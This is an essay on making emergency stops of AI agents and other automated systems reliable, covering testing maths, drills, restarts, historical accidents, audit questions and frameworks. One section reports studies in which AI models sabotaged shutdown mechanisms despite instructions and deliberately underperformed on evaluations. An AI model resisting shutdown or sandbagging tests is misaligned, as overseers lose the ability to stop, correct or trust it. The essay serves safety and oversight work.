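Penalties can make people behave worse. An operator who is punished for failing to stop a system, but not for stopping it needlessly, will stop it at the slightest doubt. Needless stops waste money on a production line and can injure people in a hospital or refinery. Even where a 1% chance of real danger justifies stopping, an operator who could lose a career over a missed stop may well stop the system at 0.1%.

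The objection is a good reason not to punish individuals for honest judgements. It is much weaker against rules like those for trading firms, which mainly penalise a company for lacking controls, procedures or working contacts, because a company can't avoid those penalties by stopping more often. An inspector can also use the same records to find wrongful stops, if they look for both kinds of error. Stopping too little appears to be the more common problem so far, given how rarely pilots abandon unstable approaches and how often someone in Perez's agentic cases had a stop available and didn't use it.

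Concealment is harder to deal with. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to the federal road-safety regulator. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, saying among other things that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

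Cruise had a strong motive to leave details out of its account of the crash, since regulators could take its cars off the road. A company that couldn't be fined or lose its permit would have had less reason to hide details, but also little reason to report the crash at all. The cover-up failed largely because the car had recorded video that regulators could compare with Cruise's account. The usual remedy is to penalize hiding a failure more heavily than the failure itself, and to keep records that the company can't secretly alter.

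Aviation also rewards people for reporting their own mistakes. In the United States, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to NASA's confidential reporting programme can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The regulator gives up some punishments but learns about many errors it would never have discovered otherwise, which is worthwhile when most of them are honest mistakes.

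AI law has started to borrow parts of this. California and Connecticut forbid developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers, and large developers must give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. California also exempts companies' incident reports from its public-records law and publishes only an anonymised annual summary. Confidentiality probably makes the reports franker, but it also means the people harmed by an incident may never learn whether anyone had to answer for it.

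## What testing before an incident involves and what it finds

A company can show an inspector a well-written stop procedure and still be unable to stop its system. The stop may go unused for years, so a fault that users would report in everyday equipment can go unnoticed until someone needs the stop in an emergency.

In 2010 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) warned offshore companies about an emergency valve on a pipeline. As with spring-loaded valves in chemical plants, a spring was meant to close it if the power failed. According to HSE's *Failure of pipeline emergency shut-down valve* (2010), the rods holding the spring's end plate had apparently corroded. The spring came loose and the valve stayed open, leaving the platform without its main means of cutting itself off from the pipeline.

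In *Proof Testing*, David Green (2016) calls such faults "unrevealed" because the equipment's automatic self-checks don't detect them. Engineers look for them with a proof test, in which they operate the equipment to see whether it works and then repair whatever has failed.

The means of stopping an AI agent can fail even if the software hasn't changed, because people keep changing the things around it. Stopping the agent may depend on an administrator's password that has expired, the phone number of someone who has left, or a list of the agent's accounts that nobody updated when it gained a new one. These problems don't affect the agent's daily work, so nobody has a reason to look for them.

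### How often to test

Suppose hidden faults appear at a constant average rate of λ (lambda) a year, and someone tests the stop every T years and repairs it at once. The chance that the stop has already broken t years after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. This chance starts at zero and rises until the next test. An emergency could come at any time in between, so the average chance that the stop fails when someone needs it is:

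1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

When λT is small, this is roughly λT/2, because a fault that appears at a random moment between two tests goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. The results below use an invented λ of 0.1, or about one hidden fault every ten years.

| Time between tests | Average chance that the stop fails when needed | Chance that it has broken by the next test |
|---|---|---|
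| Five years | 21% | 39% |
| One year | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| Three months | 1.2% | 2.5% |

The formula assumes that faults arrive at a steady rate, that emergencies are equally likely at any time, that every test finds every fault, that repairs are immediate and complete, and that testing does no damage. Some of these assumptions don't hold for software, whose faults tend to arrive when somebody changes something, so a test after each major update is probably worth more than one on a fixed date. An emergency can also cause a fault, as when a fire burns through the cable that carries the stop signal.

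The assumption that tests find every fault matters most. Suppose a quarterly test finds only 60% of faults, because it checks that the main password can be cancelled but not whether the agent has other accounts. The other 40% stay hidden until a full test, which is run every five years. The average chance of failure is then about 10%, but a manager who assumed the quarterly test found every fault would put it at 1.2%. Green notes that engineers can test different parts at different intervals. This is reasonable as long as they eventually test every part and use the right interval for each in the calculation.

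### What tests of emergency valves find

The offshore oil industry publishes unusually good figures on test failures. British law requires emergency valves on the larger pipes that connect platforms to hazardous pipelines, and companies must report any that fail. In *Learning from the Causes of Failures of Offshore Riser Emergency Shutdown Valves*, Goff (2016) estimated that companies carried out about 5,500 tests over seven years. Of these, 68 found a failure, a rate of about 1.2% compared with an industry standard of 1%. The true rate was probably higher, because only 22 of the 29 companies he contacted replied and reporting was sparse until mid-2009.

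Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, collects test results every year. In 2025, an average of 1.3% of attempts to close these valves failed, down from a long-run average of 2.0% (Havtil, 2026). In another 1.6% of tests, the valve closed but leaked too much. The norm is again 1%.

If British companies tested each valve twice a year and 1.2% of tests found a fault that had developed since the previous test, λ was about 0.024 a year. By the formula, a valve would have been out of action about 0.6% of the time on average, or almost 6% if tested every five years. But about a third of the failures in Goff's study were discovered only when a valve failed to work in a real shutdown.

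A single company can learn much less from its own results. The Norwegian facilities tested valve closure about 12 times each in 2025, so one failure was usually enough to put a facility's failure rate far above the norm. Twelve passes are also weak evidence, because a stop that failed 22% of the time would still pass twelve tests in a row about one time in twenty. A company that drills its only AI agent four times a year can find faults, but it would need decades of clean results to show that the stop is 99% reliable. Pooling results across companies, as Norway does, provides enough evidence much sooner.

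Goff also recommends recording measurements, such as how long a valve takes to close, because many companies recorded only a pass or a fail. Suppose a valve has to close within 60 seconds and takes 35, 44 and 53 seconds in successive tests. It has passed all three, but at this rate it will probably fail the next. The same applies to an AI agent that gradually takes longer to halt as it gains tools.

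### Where the minutes go

Suppose a company's AI agent makes 40 payments a minute and starts sending them all to the wrong accounts. Staff take four minutes to notice and 11 more to decide that the agent should stop. Reaching the manager who is allowed to order this takes nine minutes, and carrying out the order takes two. By then the agent has made 1,040 wrong payments.

If the company had used advance delegation, the employee who received the alert would already have had written authority to stop the agent and a list of triggers for using it.

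| Step | Minutes without advance delegation | Minutes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the fault | 4 | 4 |
| Deciding to stop | 11 | 2 |
| Reaching the authority holder | 9 | 0 |
| Carrying out the stop | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 26 | 8 |
| Wrong payments | 1,040 | 320 |

The document prevents 720 wrong payments. Engineers who replaced the two-minute stop with an instant one would have prevented only 80.

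tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026) makes a similar calculation, multiplying the rate of harmful actions by the time between the decision to stop and the actual stop. It calls the result the incident's "minimum cost floor" and says that nobody measures this delay. That is probably true, but the calculation leaves out harm done before the decision. In the example without delegation, it would count only the 440 payments sent in the last 11 minutes and omit the 600 sent while staff were noticing the fault and deciding whether to stop the system.

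The two-minute limit for a delegated decision is a guess until someone tests it. Quicker decisions may be worse, so some of the imagined incidents in a test should be false alarms in which the right choice is to leave the agent running.

### Five tests, from a conversation to a restart

Each test in the table costs more than the one above it, and finds faults that the cheaper ones miss.

| Test | Who runs it | What they record | What counts as failure |
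|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Someone from outside the team, with everyone who would take part in a stop | Each decision, who made it, and questions nobody could answer | Nobody knows who may order the stop, or two people disagree about it |
| Unannounced call to the authority holder | An auditor or a manager from another team | Time to answer, time to decide, and the decision | No answer in time and no deputy, or a holder who asks permission first |
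| Halt on a copy | Engineers, with an independent observer | Time from the order to the last action, and anything still running | Actions continue past the time limit, or the stop needs the agent's cooperation |
| Live drill on a small part | The authority holder, with someone else ready to call it off | The time each step took, and outside evidence that the part stopped | The part keeps running, stops too late, or takes other parts down with it |
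| Restart | The operator and whoever approves restarts | Time to normal work, and lost or repeated tasks | Work resumes without approval, tasks run twice, or the fault returns |

In a tabletop exercise, the people responsible talk through an imagined incident without touching the system. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that AI developers agree in advance how staff will escalate an incident, and hold regular exercises to check that this works. An hour's discussion could well have exposed the confusion over who commanded the Deepwater Horizon in an emergency. But participants tend to assume that the phone will work and that the right person will answer.

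The unannounced call tests those assumptions and measures the delay, which was nine minutes in the payments example. EU rules already require trading firms to test their out-of-hours contacts. The caller should describe a realistic alert and ask for a decision, since a holder who answers at once may still want to call the head of sales before deciding. One call isn't enough, because it could miss an occasional long delay. If the holder usually answers within three minutes but takes 40 minutes on one call in ten, the payments agent would make 1,600 payments during that delay.

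Engineers can measure the final step by halting a copy of the system, and they can repeat this as often as they like. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, built a simple simulated agent that calls a pretend paid service five times a second and never stops on its own. He wrote the code with an AI system's help and tried four remedies: a switch outside the agent, a spending limit, a pause for human approval and a detector for repeated actions.

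Hemingway's simplest switch illustrates what a tester should try. The agent checks a setting before each step and halts if the setting is "on", but keeps going if the setting is missing. Someone who only turned the switch on would see the agent halt and record a pass. They would have to delete the setting to learn that the switch can fail silently. Hemingway recommends that real systems halt when the setting is missing. The agent also checks only between steps, so it finishes the current step before halting. This hardly matters when a step takes a fifth of a second, but it matters a lot if one step transfers an hour's worth of payments.

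Tests on a copy still don't reliably show how the real system behaves under load. Summer Yue's email agent worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but in her real inbox it lost her instruction to wait.

### Breaking things on purpose at Google

In a live drill, staff stop a running system. The best-known drills in software are Google's Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT) exercises. Google engineers founded the programme in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Kripa Krishnan, who ran it, described it in *Weathering the Unexpected* as an annual event lasting several days, in which staff break live systems to find weaknesses. They keep key employees, experts and leaders out of the exercise to see whether everyone else can manage. These drills test whether services survive a failure, but a stop drill can use the same method to test whether a system halts.

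One drill simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters that knocked out a data centre. Network Computing's *Google Vs. Zombies -- And Worse* reports that some internal systems had inadequate backups. Some engineers had set their systems to switch to computers in the company's Mountain View offices, but nobody could reach those computers because the simulated earthquake had also disabled the system that checks logins. A stop command can easily have the same weakness, for example if operators have to log in through a service that the faulty agent has overloaded.

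At Google, the purpose of a drill is to find faults. Workshop notes in *Failure Is Not an Option* (From Grumpy's Garage, 2015) give "FAILURE" as the measure of success and advise organisers to rethink the design of any test where everything went well. Staff called proctors run the individual tests, and a central team collects the reports and follows up on repairs.

For the payments agent, a first live drill might halt 1% of payments for ten minutes. That share normally amounts to one payment every two and a half minutes, so an observer would have to wait most of the ten minutes to be reasonably sure that no payments were going through because of the stop. Once that works, the company could try a larger share at a busier time.

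The drill should start with a harmless planted fault, because an exercise that starts with the order to stop can't measure how long staff take to notice a problem. Hemingway retells a widely shared story about four AI agents that ran for 11 days while two of them sent each other messages in a loop. Every automatic health check passed, and a perfect stop button would not have helped because nobody noticed the problem until a bill for $47,000 arrived.

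### Testing the restart

Planners easily forget about restarting a system after a stop. Perez observes that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit how to restart a system, although the government and Anthropic brought back the Fable and Mythos models in stages, with evidence at each stage. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from failures* advises engineers to time how long a system takes to resume normal work, check that time against a target set beforehand, and compare copies of its database from before and after the failure.

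After a 30-minute halt, the payments agent would have about 1,200 payments waiting. Sending them all at once might set off the bank's fraud controls, and if the agent had lost track of which payments it had already made, it might pay some suppliers twice. Staff can check for both problems on a copy of the agent before risking real money.

In the drill, people should also do some of the work without the agent. A speaker in *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety* argues that people won't use an off switch unless they have a working human backup, because switching off costs too much. If a clerk needs two minutes for a payment, replacing this agent would take 80 clerks, which no company will keep on standby. But a drill could show that three clerks can handle the urgent payments for an afternoon, and a manager who knows that will find it much easier to order a stop.

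### Tests of whether AI models resist

Most published stop tests on AI check whether a model tries to prevent its own shutdown. In the largest one that Perez describes, Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, giving them a task that a shutdown mechanism would interrupt. Some models sabotaged the mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even though the researchers had explicitly told them to allow the shutdown. Most of the models resisted more often when that instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to take priority over anything a user types.

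The models Perez names from this experiment, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, are no longer the newest, and the situations were artificial. In a benchmark with more realistic scenarios, resisting shutdown was among the rarer forms of misbehaviour, at about 16%, but that is still far too high for a stop that works only if the agent consents. In one study of gradual drift, a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average between three and four steps before they happened. That gives a person time to intervene if the agent takes an hour over four steps, but not if it makes four payments in six seconds, as the payments agent does.

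Perez notes that AI models often suspect they are being tested, and that researchers have shown they can deliberately do badly on an evaluation. A model that suspects a test might allow a shutdown that it would resist in real use, or it might treat a contrived scenario as a puzzle and resist more than it normally would. The percentages from these experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would resist in real use.

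This objection is much weaker against tests of a stop outside the agent. If an operator cancels the agent's passwords, whether the bank rejects its next payment doesn't depend on whether the agent suspects a test. Testers can make the test harder by telling a copy of the agent to get around the stop, in a sealed environment with pretend money. If the copy finds a way, engineers can block it before an agent finds it unprompted. If the copy fails, that provides some reassurance, but a more capable model might still succeed, so the company needs to repeat the test whenever it changes models.

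Hardly any results from stopping working agents have been published. Perez cites *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which found that the developers of 25 out of 30 deployed agents disclosed no internal safety results. No AI company appears to have published a measurement of how long an agent took to stop in a live drill, whereas Norwegian oil companies reported about 840 valve-closure tests to their regulator for 2025.

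### A test that the train passed

The engineer who parked the oil train above Lac-Mégantic in July 2013 set seven hand brakes, on the five locomotives and two other cars, and tested them. Railway rules required the hand brakes alone to hold the train, and a test to prove it. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, he left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test. The train did not move, which gave the false impression that the hand brakes were enough.

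The test result no longer applied once the people who dealt with the locomotive fire left the engine off, because the air brakes relied on that engine. The train began to move about 59 minutes later and reached 65 miles an hour.

The board surveyed other crews for the report that accompanies its *Rail transportation safety investigation R13D0054* (2014) and found that they did the test in different ways, which suggests the problem went beyond one man's slip. Some released all the air brakes and tried to move the train, while others left the locomotives' brakes on. A test procedure has to specify what to switch off first, or some people will test the wrong thing and record a pass in good faith.

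The timing of a test also matters, because some faults develop gradually. In 2019 a Canadian grain train made an emergency stop on a steep mountain line in British Columbia and stood for two hours and 45 minutes before a relief crew took over. About ten minutes later it rolled away, and all three crew members died. Trains' *Canadian investigators* reports that tests on the surviving cars showed their brakes losing pressure over time, so a check just after the train stopped would have found nothing wrong. The usual pre-departure test could also miss weak brakes. According to Railway Age's *Brake Defects Plague Canada’s Aging Grain Cars*, engineers had already complained about weak brakes on grain trains that had passed it.

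To check that an AI agent stays stopped, testers should remove anything other than the stop order that might be keeping it stopped, then wait to see whether it starts again. They could restart the server, let any temporary block expire and close the laptop of the engineer who carried out the stop. If the agent has work scheduled overnight, the test has to last until morning. The test is safest on a copy of the agent with no access to real accounts.

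### Outages and well-rehearsed staff

Tests can do harm. In February 2024, one person died when a rescue helicopter serving Norway's offshore industry crashed during a training exercise, according to Havtil. When a test of an AI agent does harm, it is usually by interrupting work that was going well. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* attributes the same harm to real stops. Google limits the risk with rules for its drills. Real emergencies take priority, staff label every drill message, and drills must not harm anyone outside the company.

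For the payments agent, four ten-minute drills a year on 1% of the payments would delay about 16 payments. Running the drills on the whole system would delay about 1,600, by a few minutes each, and a late payment is much easier to put right than one sent to a stranger. Stopping an aircraft's system in flight or a patient's ventilator could do serious harm, so those stops should be tested in a simulator or during planned maintenance.

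Another objection is that staff perform unusually well when they have prepared for a drill. If everyone knows that it is on Tuesday at ten, the authority holder will be waiting by the phone. Repeating a test until it succeeds can also make results misleading. HSE's *Pipeline Riser emergency shut down valves* reports that inspectors found valves that had failed their first test and were retested until they passed, after which the companies kept using them as normal. Only the first attempt should count, because in an emergency the valve has to work the first time.

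Drills are more useful when they come as a surprise, and excluding the experts, as Google did, also helps. But Krishnan told Network Computing that Hurricane Sandy in 2012 revealed many gaps the drills had missed, and that some of Google's solutions were "somewhat contrived". A cautious planner would treat the time it takes to halt a system in a drill as a best case. If the payments team takes eight minutes in a drill, the company might assume 16 for a real incident and ask whether it could afford 640 wrong payments.

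Practice also makes people respond faster in a real emergency, which is one of the main reasons to run drills. The results are misleading only if the people who practised aren't the ones on duty when an emergency happens. Rotating the drills across shifts, including nights and holidays, mostly solves this.

### What Ignalina found and Chernobyl ignored

Testing is of little use if nobody acts on the results. In late 1983, engineers tested the control rods during the startup of two new Soviet reactors of the same type, Unit 1 at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl in Ukraine. They found that the emergency shutdown could briefly increase the reactor's power.

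The rods slow the nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons, and operators raise them to increase power. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing section, with water beneath it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing section arrived. The rods also took 18 seconds to go all the way in. According to a translated letter published by Forgotten Chernobyl, engineers had seen slightly smaller effects of this kind at Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4.

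*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, includes a Soviet commission's account of how people responded to the result. The reactor's scientific supervisors warned that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations". The chief designer informed the other plants, promised design changes and recommended that operators fully raise no more than 150 of the 211 rods. The design changes were never made, and the plants never adopted the limit. The commission later concluded that even this limit would have allowed dangerous rod positions, so the proposed remedy also needed testing. The advisers described an apparently widespread belief that the conditions in which the flaw mattered would never occur.

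They occurred at Unit 4 on 26 April 1986, during a turbine test. The plan called for at least 700 megawatts of reactor power. The operators couldn't reach that level and went ahead at about 200, with almost all the control rods raised. When they triggered the emergency shutdown, the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The IAEA's advisers couldn't be certain that the rods caused the surge, since the reactor had other serious flaws, but they thought the shutdown may well have been the decisive factor. They also criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot instead of halting it and reviewing the plan.

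Less than six weeks after the accident, the authorities announced measures for the remaining reactors of this type. One was to reset the switches that limited how far the rods could rise, so that the rods always stayed 1.2 metres inside the core. Nobody had made this fairly simple change in the two and a half years since the tests.

Offshore companies have been slow to fix known faults too. In Goff's study, 45% of the emergency valves that failed had failed before. For more than a quarter, staff had merely worked the valves back and forth or lubricated them before putting them back into service. Piper Bravo, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha, has had similar trouble. In June 2025 HSE warned its operator, Neo Next, that some emergency valves were closing too slowly and others were no longer reliable enough to prevent a major accident. In January 2026 the platform had an emergency shutdown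 after a leak. Baker reports in *Piper Bravo remains in shutdown as operator receives third warning* that soon after the platform restarted, the valve on its oil export pipeline failed to close fully. Neo Next halted production itself, but HSE wasn't told for another four days.

Each fault a test finds needs a named person to fix it, a deadline and a repeat test. The system also needs a restriction in the meantime, because it is running with a stop known to be defective. The restriction should take effect automatically, so that nobody has to argue for it against people who want the system at full speed. For example, if the payments agent failed a drill, its limit could drop from 40 payments a minute to four until it passed. A stop that took 26 minutes would then let through 104 wrong payments instead of 1,040.

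## The questions an auditor or consultant can ask

Few people who judge whether a company can stop its systems run a drill there themselves. An auditor or consultant usually gets a few days, some interviews and the documents the client hands over. Twelve questions can uncover most weaknesses in how a company stops its systems, provided the interviewer asks for proof of each answer.

Suppose the client is a food wholesaler. Thirty robots move pallets around its cold store, and an AI agent orders stock day and night, spending about £300 a minute. The wholesaler rents the agent from a software supplier, which rents the model from its developer. The interviewer should ask about the robots and the agent separately, because the company may be able to stop one in seconds but have no way to stop the other.

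### Who may stop which system

| Question | Weak answer | Sound answer | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which systems act without anyone approving each step? | "Just the robots, I think." | A list of every such system, with what it can spend, move or delete | The list matches the company's logins, payment records and supplier invoices |
| 2. Who may stop each one right now, without asking anyone? | "Operations would handle that." | "The shift supervisor. Today that's Maria." | A written delegation, and Maria's own account of it |
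| 3. Who stands in at night, or if that person is ill? | "They'd ring me at home." | "The night supervisor, who has her own login." | Last month's rota, the login records and an unannounced call |
| 4. What would make you stop it? | "If it did something really wrong." | "An order over £20,000 that nobody expected, or an alert I can't explain in five minutes." | Written triggers, and what staff did after past alerts |

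The list of systems comes first because managers can't say who stops a system they have forgotten. They tend to leave out small systems, such as a chatbot that can issue refunds. The interviewer can find these by looking at the access that lets systems act and tracing what uses it. For example, if the bank's records show a login that makes payments at four in the morning, someone should be able to explain whose it is.

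Without the words "right now" in the second question, people describe the organisation chart. Once the manager has given a name, the interviewer should find that person. If Maria is surprised to hear that she may stop the agent, the written delegation has had no effect. Popovski, in *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, recommends that boards approve a statement of authority for each agent, covering the decisions it may make, its limits and the events that require escalation to a person. This statement is useful to ask for, but a company can easily write down what an agent may do without recording who may stop it.

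To check night cover, the interviewer should pick a date from last month, preferably a Sunday, and compare the rota with the login records to see whether the people scheduled to work were there.

The best way to check triggers is to look at past alerts. If the agent went over the £20,000 limit six times in the spring and nobody stopped it, the supervisor is using some other trigger. That trigger may be better, in which case the company should write it down.

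### Whether the stop would get through

| Question | Weak answer | Sound answer | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. How does an alert reach the person who can stop it? | "It sends an email." | "It rings my phone, then my deputy's after two minutes." | A test alert, timed on the spot |
| 6. Which suppliers would have to act, and what have they agreed to do? | "They're very responsive." | "They must cut the agent off within 15 minutes of our call, at any hour." | The contract, and a call to the emergency number |
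| 7. What keeps running after the stop? | "Nothing. It's off." | "Orders that suppliers have accepted. We cancel those by phone." | A halt on a copy, then a search for unfinished work |
| 8. Who confirms that it has stopped? | "The light goes red." | "Finance checks with the bank that payments have ceased." | Records from outside the system, with times |

Knight Capital's staff generally didn't read the emails that could have warned them. So when an interviewer is told that the system "sends an alert", they should ask someone to trigger one and see who notices it.

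Suppliers may answer the sixth question with something that sounds like a way to stop the system but isn't. After the Seoul summit of May 2024, news outlets reported that 16 large AI companies had agreed to build a kill switch. Hemingway (2026), in *Should organisations build their own AI kill switches?*, found that the text of the agreement never uses the phrase. The companies had voluntarily promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a set threshold. That promise gives the wholesaler no way to halt an agent that is already ordering fish.

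The interviewer should also ask the software supplier who it would have to call to get the model switched off, because the contract may guarantee an answer within 15 minutes from a firm that can't switch it off itself.

The seventh question covers work the company still needs done after a stop, as well as anything the system leaves behind that could do harm. Frozen food may thaw on the loading dock if the robots stop, and some shelves will be empty by the next afternoon if the agent stops. A supervisor who has no plan for either problem will be slower to order a stop.

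### What happens afterwards

| Question | Weak answer | Sound answer | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Who may restart it, and on what evidence? | "Whoever's around, once it looks fine." | "The operations director, after the supervisor has explained the cause in writing." | The record of the last restart |
| 10. When did you last test the stop, and how long did it take? | "The installers tested it." | "In September, at night. It took six minutes." | The original log, including the first attempt |
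| 11. What failed, and who fixed it? | "Nothing. It all went well." | "The deputy's login had expired. Sam renewed it and we repeated the test." | A list of faults with the dates of repeat tests |
| 12. What happens to someone who stops it wrongly, or fails to stop it? | "That's never come up." | "We don't punish an honest mistake either way, but we do ask what happened." | What happened to the last few people, in their own words |

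A test record with no failures is somewhat suspicious, since even the emergency valves on Norwegian oil platforms sometimes fail their tests. The company may have been running easy drills or recording only the successful ones.

The question about punishment comes last because it is the most awkward, and people answer it more freely once they have talked for a while. It covers both needless and missed stops because a company can punish either too heavily. Operators are better sources on this than managers. The interviewer should also look at how the company pays its supervisors. If Maria loses part of her bonus for every hour that the robots stand still, a policy against punishing her for stopping them does little to protect her.

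### Comparing the operator, the executive and the supplier

A system's operator, the executive responsible for it and the company that supplies it often give different answers to the same question. The interviewer should see them separately, because an operator will usually give the official answer if the executive is in the room. The interviewer should also ask each of them in the same words, and finish before any of them hears the others' answers.

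Here is how three of the questions might go at the wholesaler.

| Question | Night supervisor | Operations director | Software supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop the agent at 3 am? | "I'd ring the duty manager first." | "The night supervisor can do it." | "Anyone with an administrator's login." |
| How long would that take? | "Half an hour, if he picks up." | "A minute or two." | "Ten seconds." |
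| When did anyone last test it? | "Never on my shift." | "We do it every quarter." | "We've no record of a full stop since March." |

All three may be telling the truth. The director assigned the night supervisor the authority to halt the system, but she never received it. The supplier measures the time from the click to the halt, the director assumes the supervisor has already decided, and the supervisor includes the phone call. Her half hour is the closest to how long the company would take to halt the system, although it leaves out the time it takes to notice the fault.

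If the director and the night supervisor disagree about whether she can stop the agent, the auditor should record that as a finding, whoever is right. The auditor should go by the supervisor's answer on whether she has the authority, because a supervisor who thinks she needs permission will ask for it. To check whether she has the means, the auditor should ask the supplier for the list of administrators and then watch one of them stop a copy of the agent. If all the logins belong to day staff, the director was wrong about both the night supervisor's authority and her ability to stop the agent.

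Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three people may have read the same procedure that morning. Identical wording suggests that somebody briefed them. When the answers agree, the auditor should spend the remaining time on demonstrations, starting with the answer that would do the most damage if all three were wrong.

This method can expose the operator. If a report quotes "the night supervisor" and there is only one, the director knows who contradicted him. Interviewing several operators from different shifts makes each of them somewhat harder to identify, and also shows whether operators on one shift know something that those on another don't.

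### What the published frameworks ask for

A director may reply that the company already follows a recognised framework. The best known for this purpose is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Under item 2.4 of *Manage*, part of the accompanying playbook, organisations should have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and staff should understand who is responsible for doing so. NIST suggests setting thresholds, planning backups, working out what else a shutdown would affect, keeping the evidence and setting criteria for returning the system to service. A separate item covers emergencies involving suppliers' systems.

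That covers about half of the twelve questions. Item 2.4 leaves out night cover, the time it takes to reach the person in charge, outside confirmation of the halt and the treatment of someone who wrongly stops a system. It also recommends regularly reviewing the shutdown procedures, which a manager can do without stopping anything. Item 2.3 is a little stronger because it advises organisations to "verify" their processes for deactivating systems, which an auditor could reasonably take to mean testing them. NIST's supplement on generative AI, which myctrl.tools reproduces, adds procedures for escalating incidents and a plan for telling people about a shutdown.

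NIST calls the playbook's suggestions voluntary and describes the playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety". NIST is also updating the framework, so an auditor should write down which version the client used.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI in an organisation, and an outside body can certify a company against it. It requires the company to assess and treat risks, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. NIST has matched its framework to a late draft of the standard, pairing its item on periodic review with the clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. A certificate is decent evidence that the wholesaler has a working process for finding risks, but poor evidence that the night supervisor can stop the agent, because the certifier looks at the process across the company and may never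 have examined that agent. The auditor should at least ask which sites and systems the certificate covers.

Microsoft wrote its Responsible AI Standard for its own products, though other companies borrow from it. Version 2 required Microsoft teams to review each system's impact assessment at least once a year, and again before adding a use or moving to a new release stage. Microsoft has since rewritten the standard, so a client that still cites version 2 is using rules that Microsoft has replaced. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the standard now has separate parts for models, platform services and applications, with core requirements that always apply and others for particular situations. The new version also sets requirements for AI agents, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, and IT Brief UK reports more emphasis on agents' identities,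 their permission to use tools and the monitoring of their actions. These controls help staff stop an agent. If it has its own identity, they can find it in the logs and cut it off without disabling anything else.

ISACA gives the most practical advice. ISACA (2026) quotes a post by Tamim Ahmed, who argues that a real incident calls for clear ownership, escalation paths, decision authority, fallback options and tested procedures. Ahmed would ask who can halt a process, "under what conditions and within what timeframe". NIST's item lacks that time limit. Axelrod (2023), in *Reducing Human and AI Risk in Autonomous Systems*, had already called for an off switch in every autonomous system and for final tests in real-world settings. Both are articles by individual writers, so a company can ignore them without failing any ISACA requirement.

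Security teams often meet these ideas in a catalogue of controls. Secure Controls Framework's *Responsibility To Supersede, Deactivate and/or Disengage AI & Autonomous Technologies* (2026) is one of 1,534 entries in its catalogue. It repeats much of NIST's wording and has the company define the criteria for deactivating a system and who is responsible. A manager could meet this requirement in two sentences, and an auditor with so many other entries to check might well accept them.

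### Grading a finding

NIST suggests ranking risks by their impact and likelihood. That suits most risks, but an emergency stop exists for rare events, so a low likelihood can put almost any fault in it at the bottom of the list. An auditor can better judge these faults by assuming that the emergency has happened and asking whether the stop would keep the harm within what the company can bear. The auditor can then use likelihood to decide which of two equally serious faults the company should fix first.

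If the wholesaler can afford £3,000 of unwanted orders and the agent spends £300 a minute, it has ten minutes to stop the agent after a fault starts. Suppose stopping the agent takes 47 minutes in an unannounced night drill with test orders. In a real fault, the agent could spend £14,100 in that time.

| Grade | When to use it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Before the stop takes effect, someone could be badly hurt or the system could do damage that nobody can repair | Restrict the system the same day |
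| Major | The stop takes too long or depends on one person being available, but the damage is repairable | 30 days, with a restriction until then |
| Minor | The stop works in time, but a record or instruction is wrong | Before the next test |

The 47-minute stop is a major finding rather than a critical one because the company can cancel most of the orders or resell the food. A blocked emergency button in the aisle where the robots work would be critical, even if no robot has ever hit anyone.

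Small faults can add up. If the phone number for either the supervisor or the deputy is out of date, the problem is minor as long as the other person answers. If both numbers are out of date, nobody gets the call, so the auditor should grade the two faults together.

If the client can't or won't demonstrate a stop, the auditor should grade it as though it doesn't work and record that it wasn't demonstrated. This can be unfair to a company whose stop works, but the company can correct the grade in an afternoon by demonstrating it.

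### Writing it up

A finding has to convince a reader who wasn't there and would prefer it to be wrong. The finding about the night shift might look like this.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Nobody on the night shift can stop the ordering agent |
| Evidence | Night drill, 14 October: 47 minutes from the planted fault to the last test order. All three administrator logins belong to day staff |
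| Consequence | Up to £14,100 of unwanted orders, against a limit of £3,000 |
| Cause | The delegation names "the shift supervisor", but the company gave night supervisors neither a login nor training |
| Action | Give each night supervisor a login and practice in using it |
| Owner | The operations director, by name |
| Deadline | 13 November |
| Until then | The agent places no orders between 10 pm and 6 am |
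| Closed when | A night supervisor stops the agent within ten minutes, without warning |

The owner of a repair should be a person who controls the money and staff it needs. If the owner is "the IT department", no one person has to explain why the repair hasn't been made. The auditor shouldn't be the owner either, because they would then be checking their own work.

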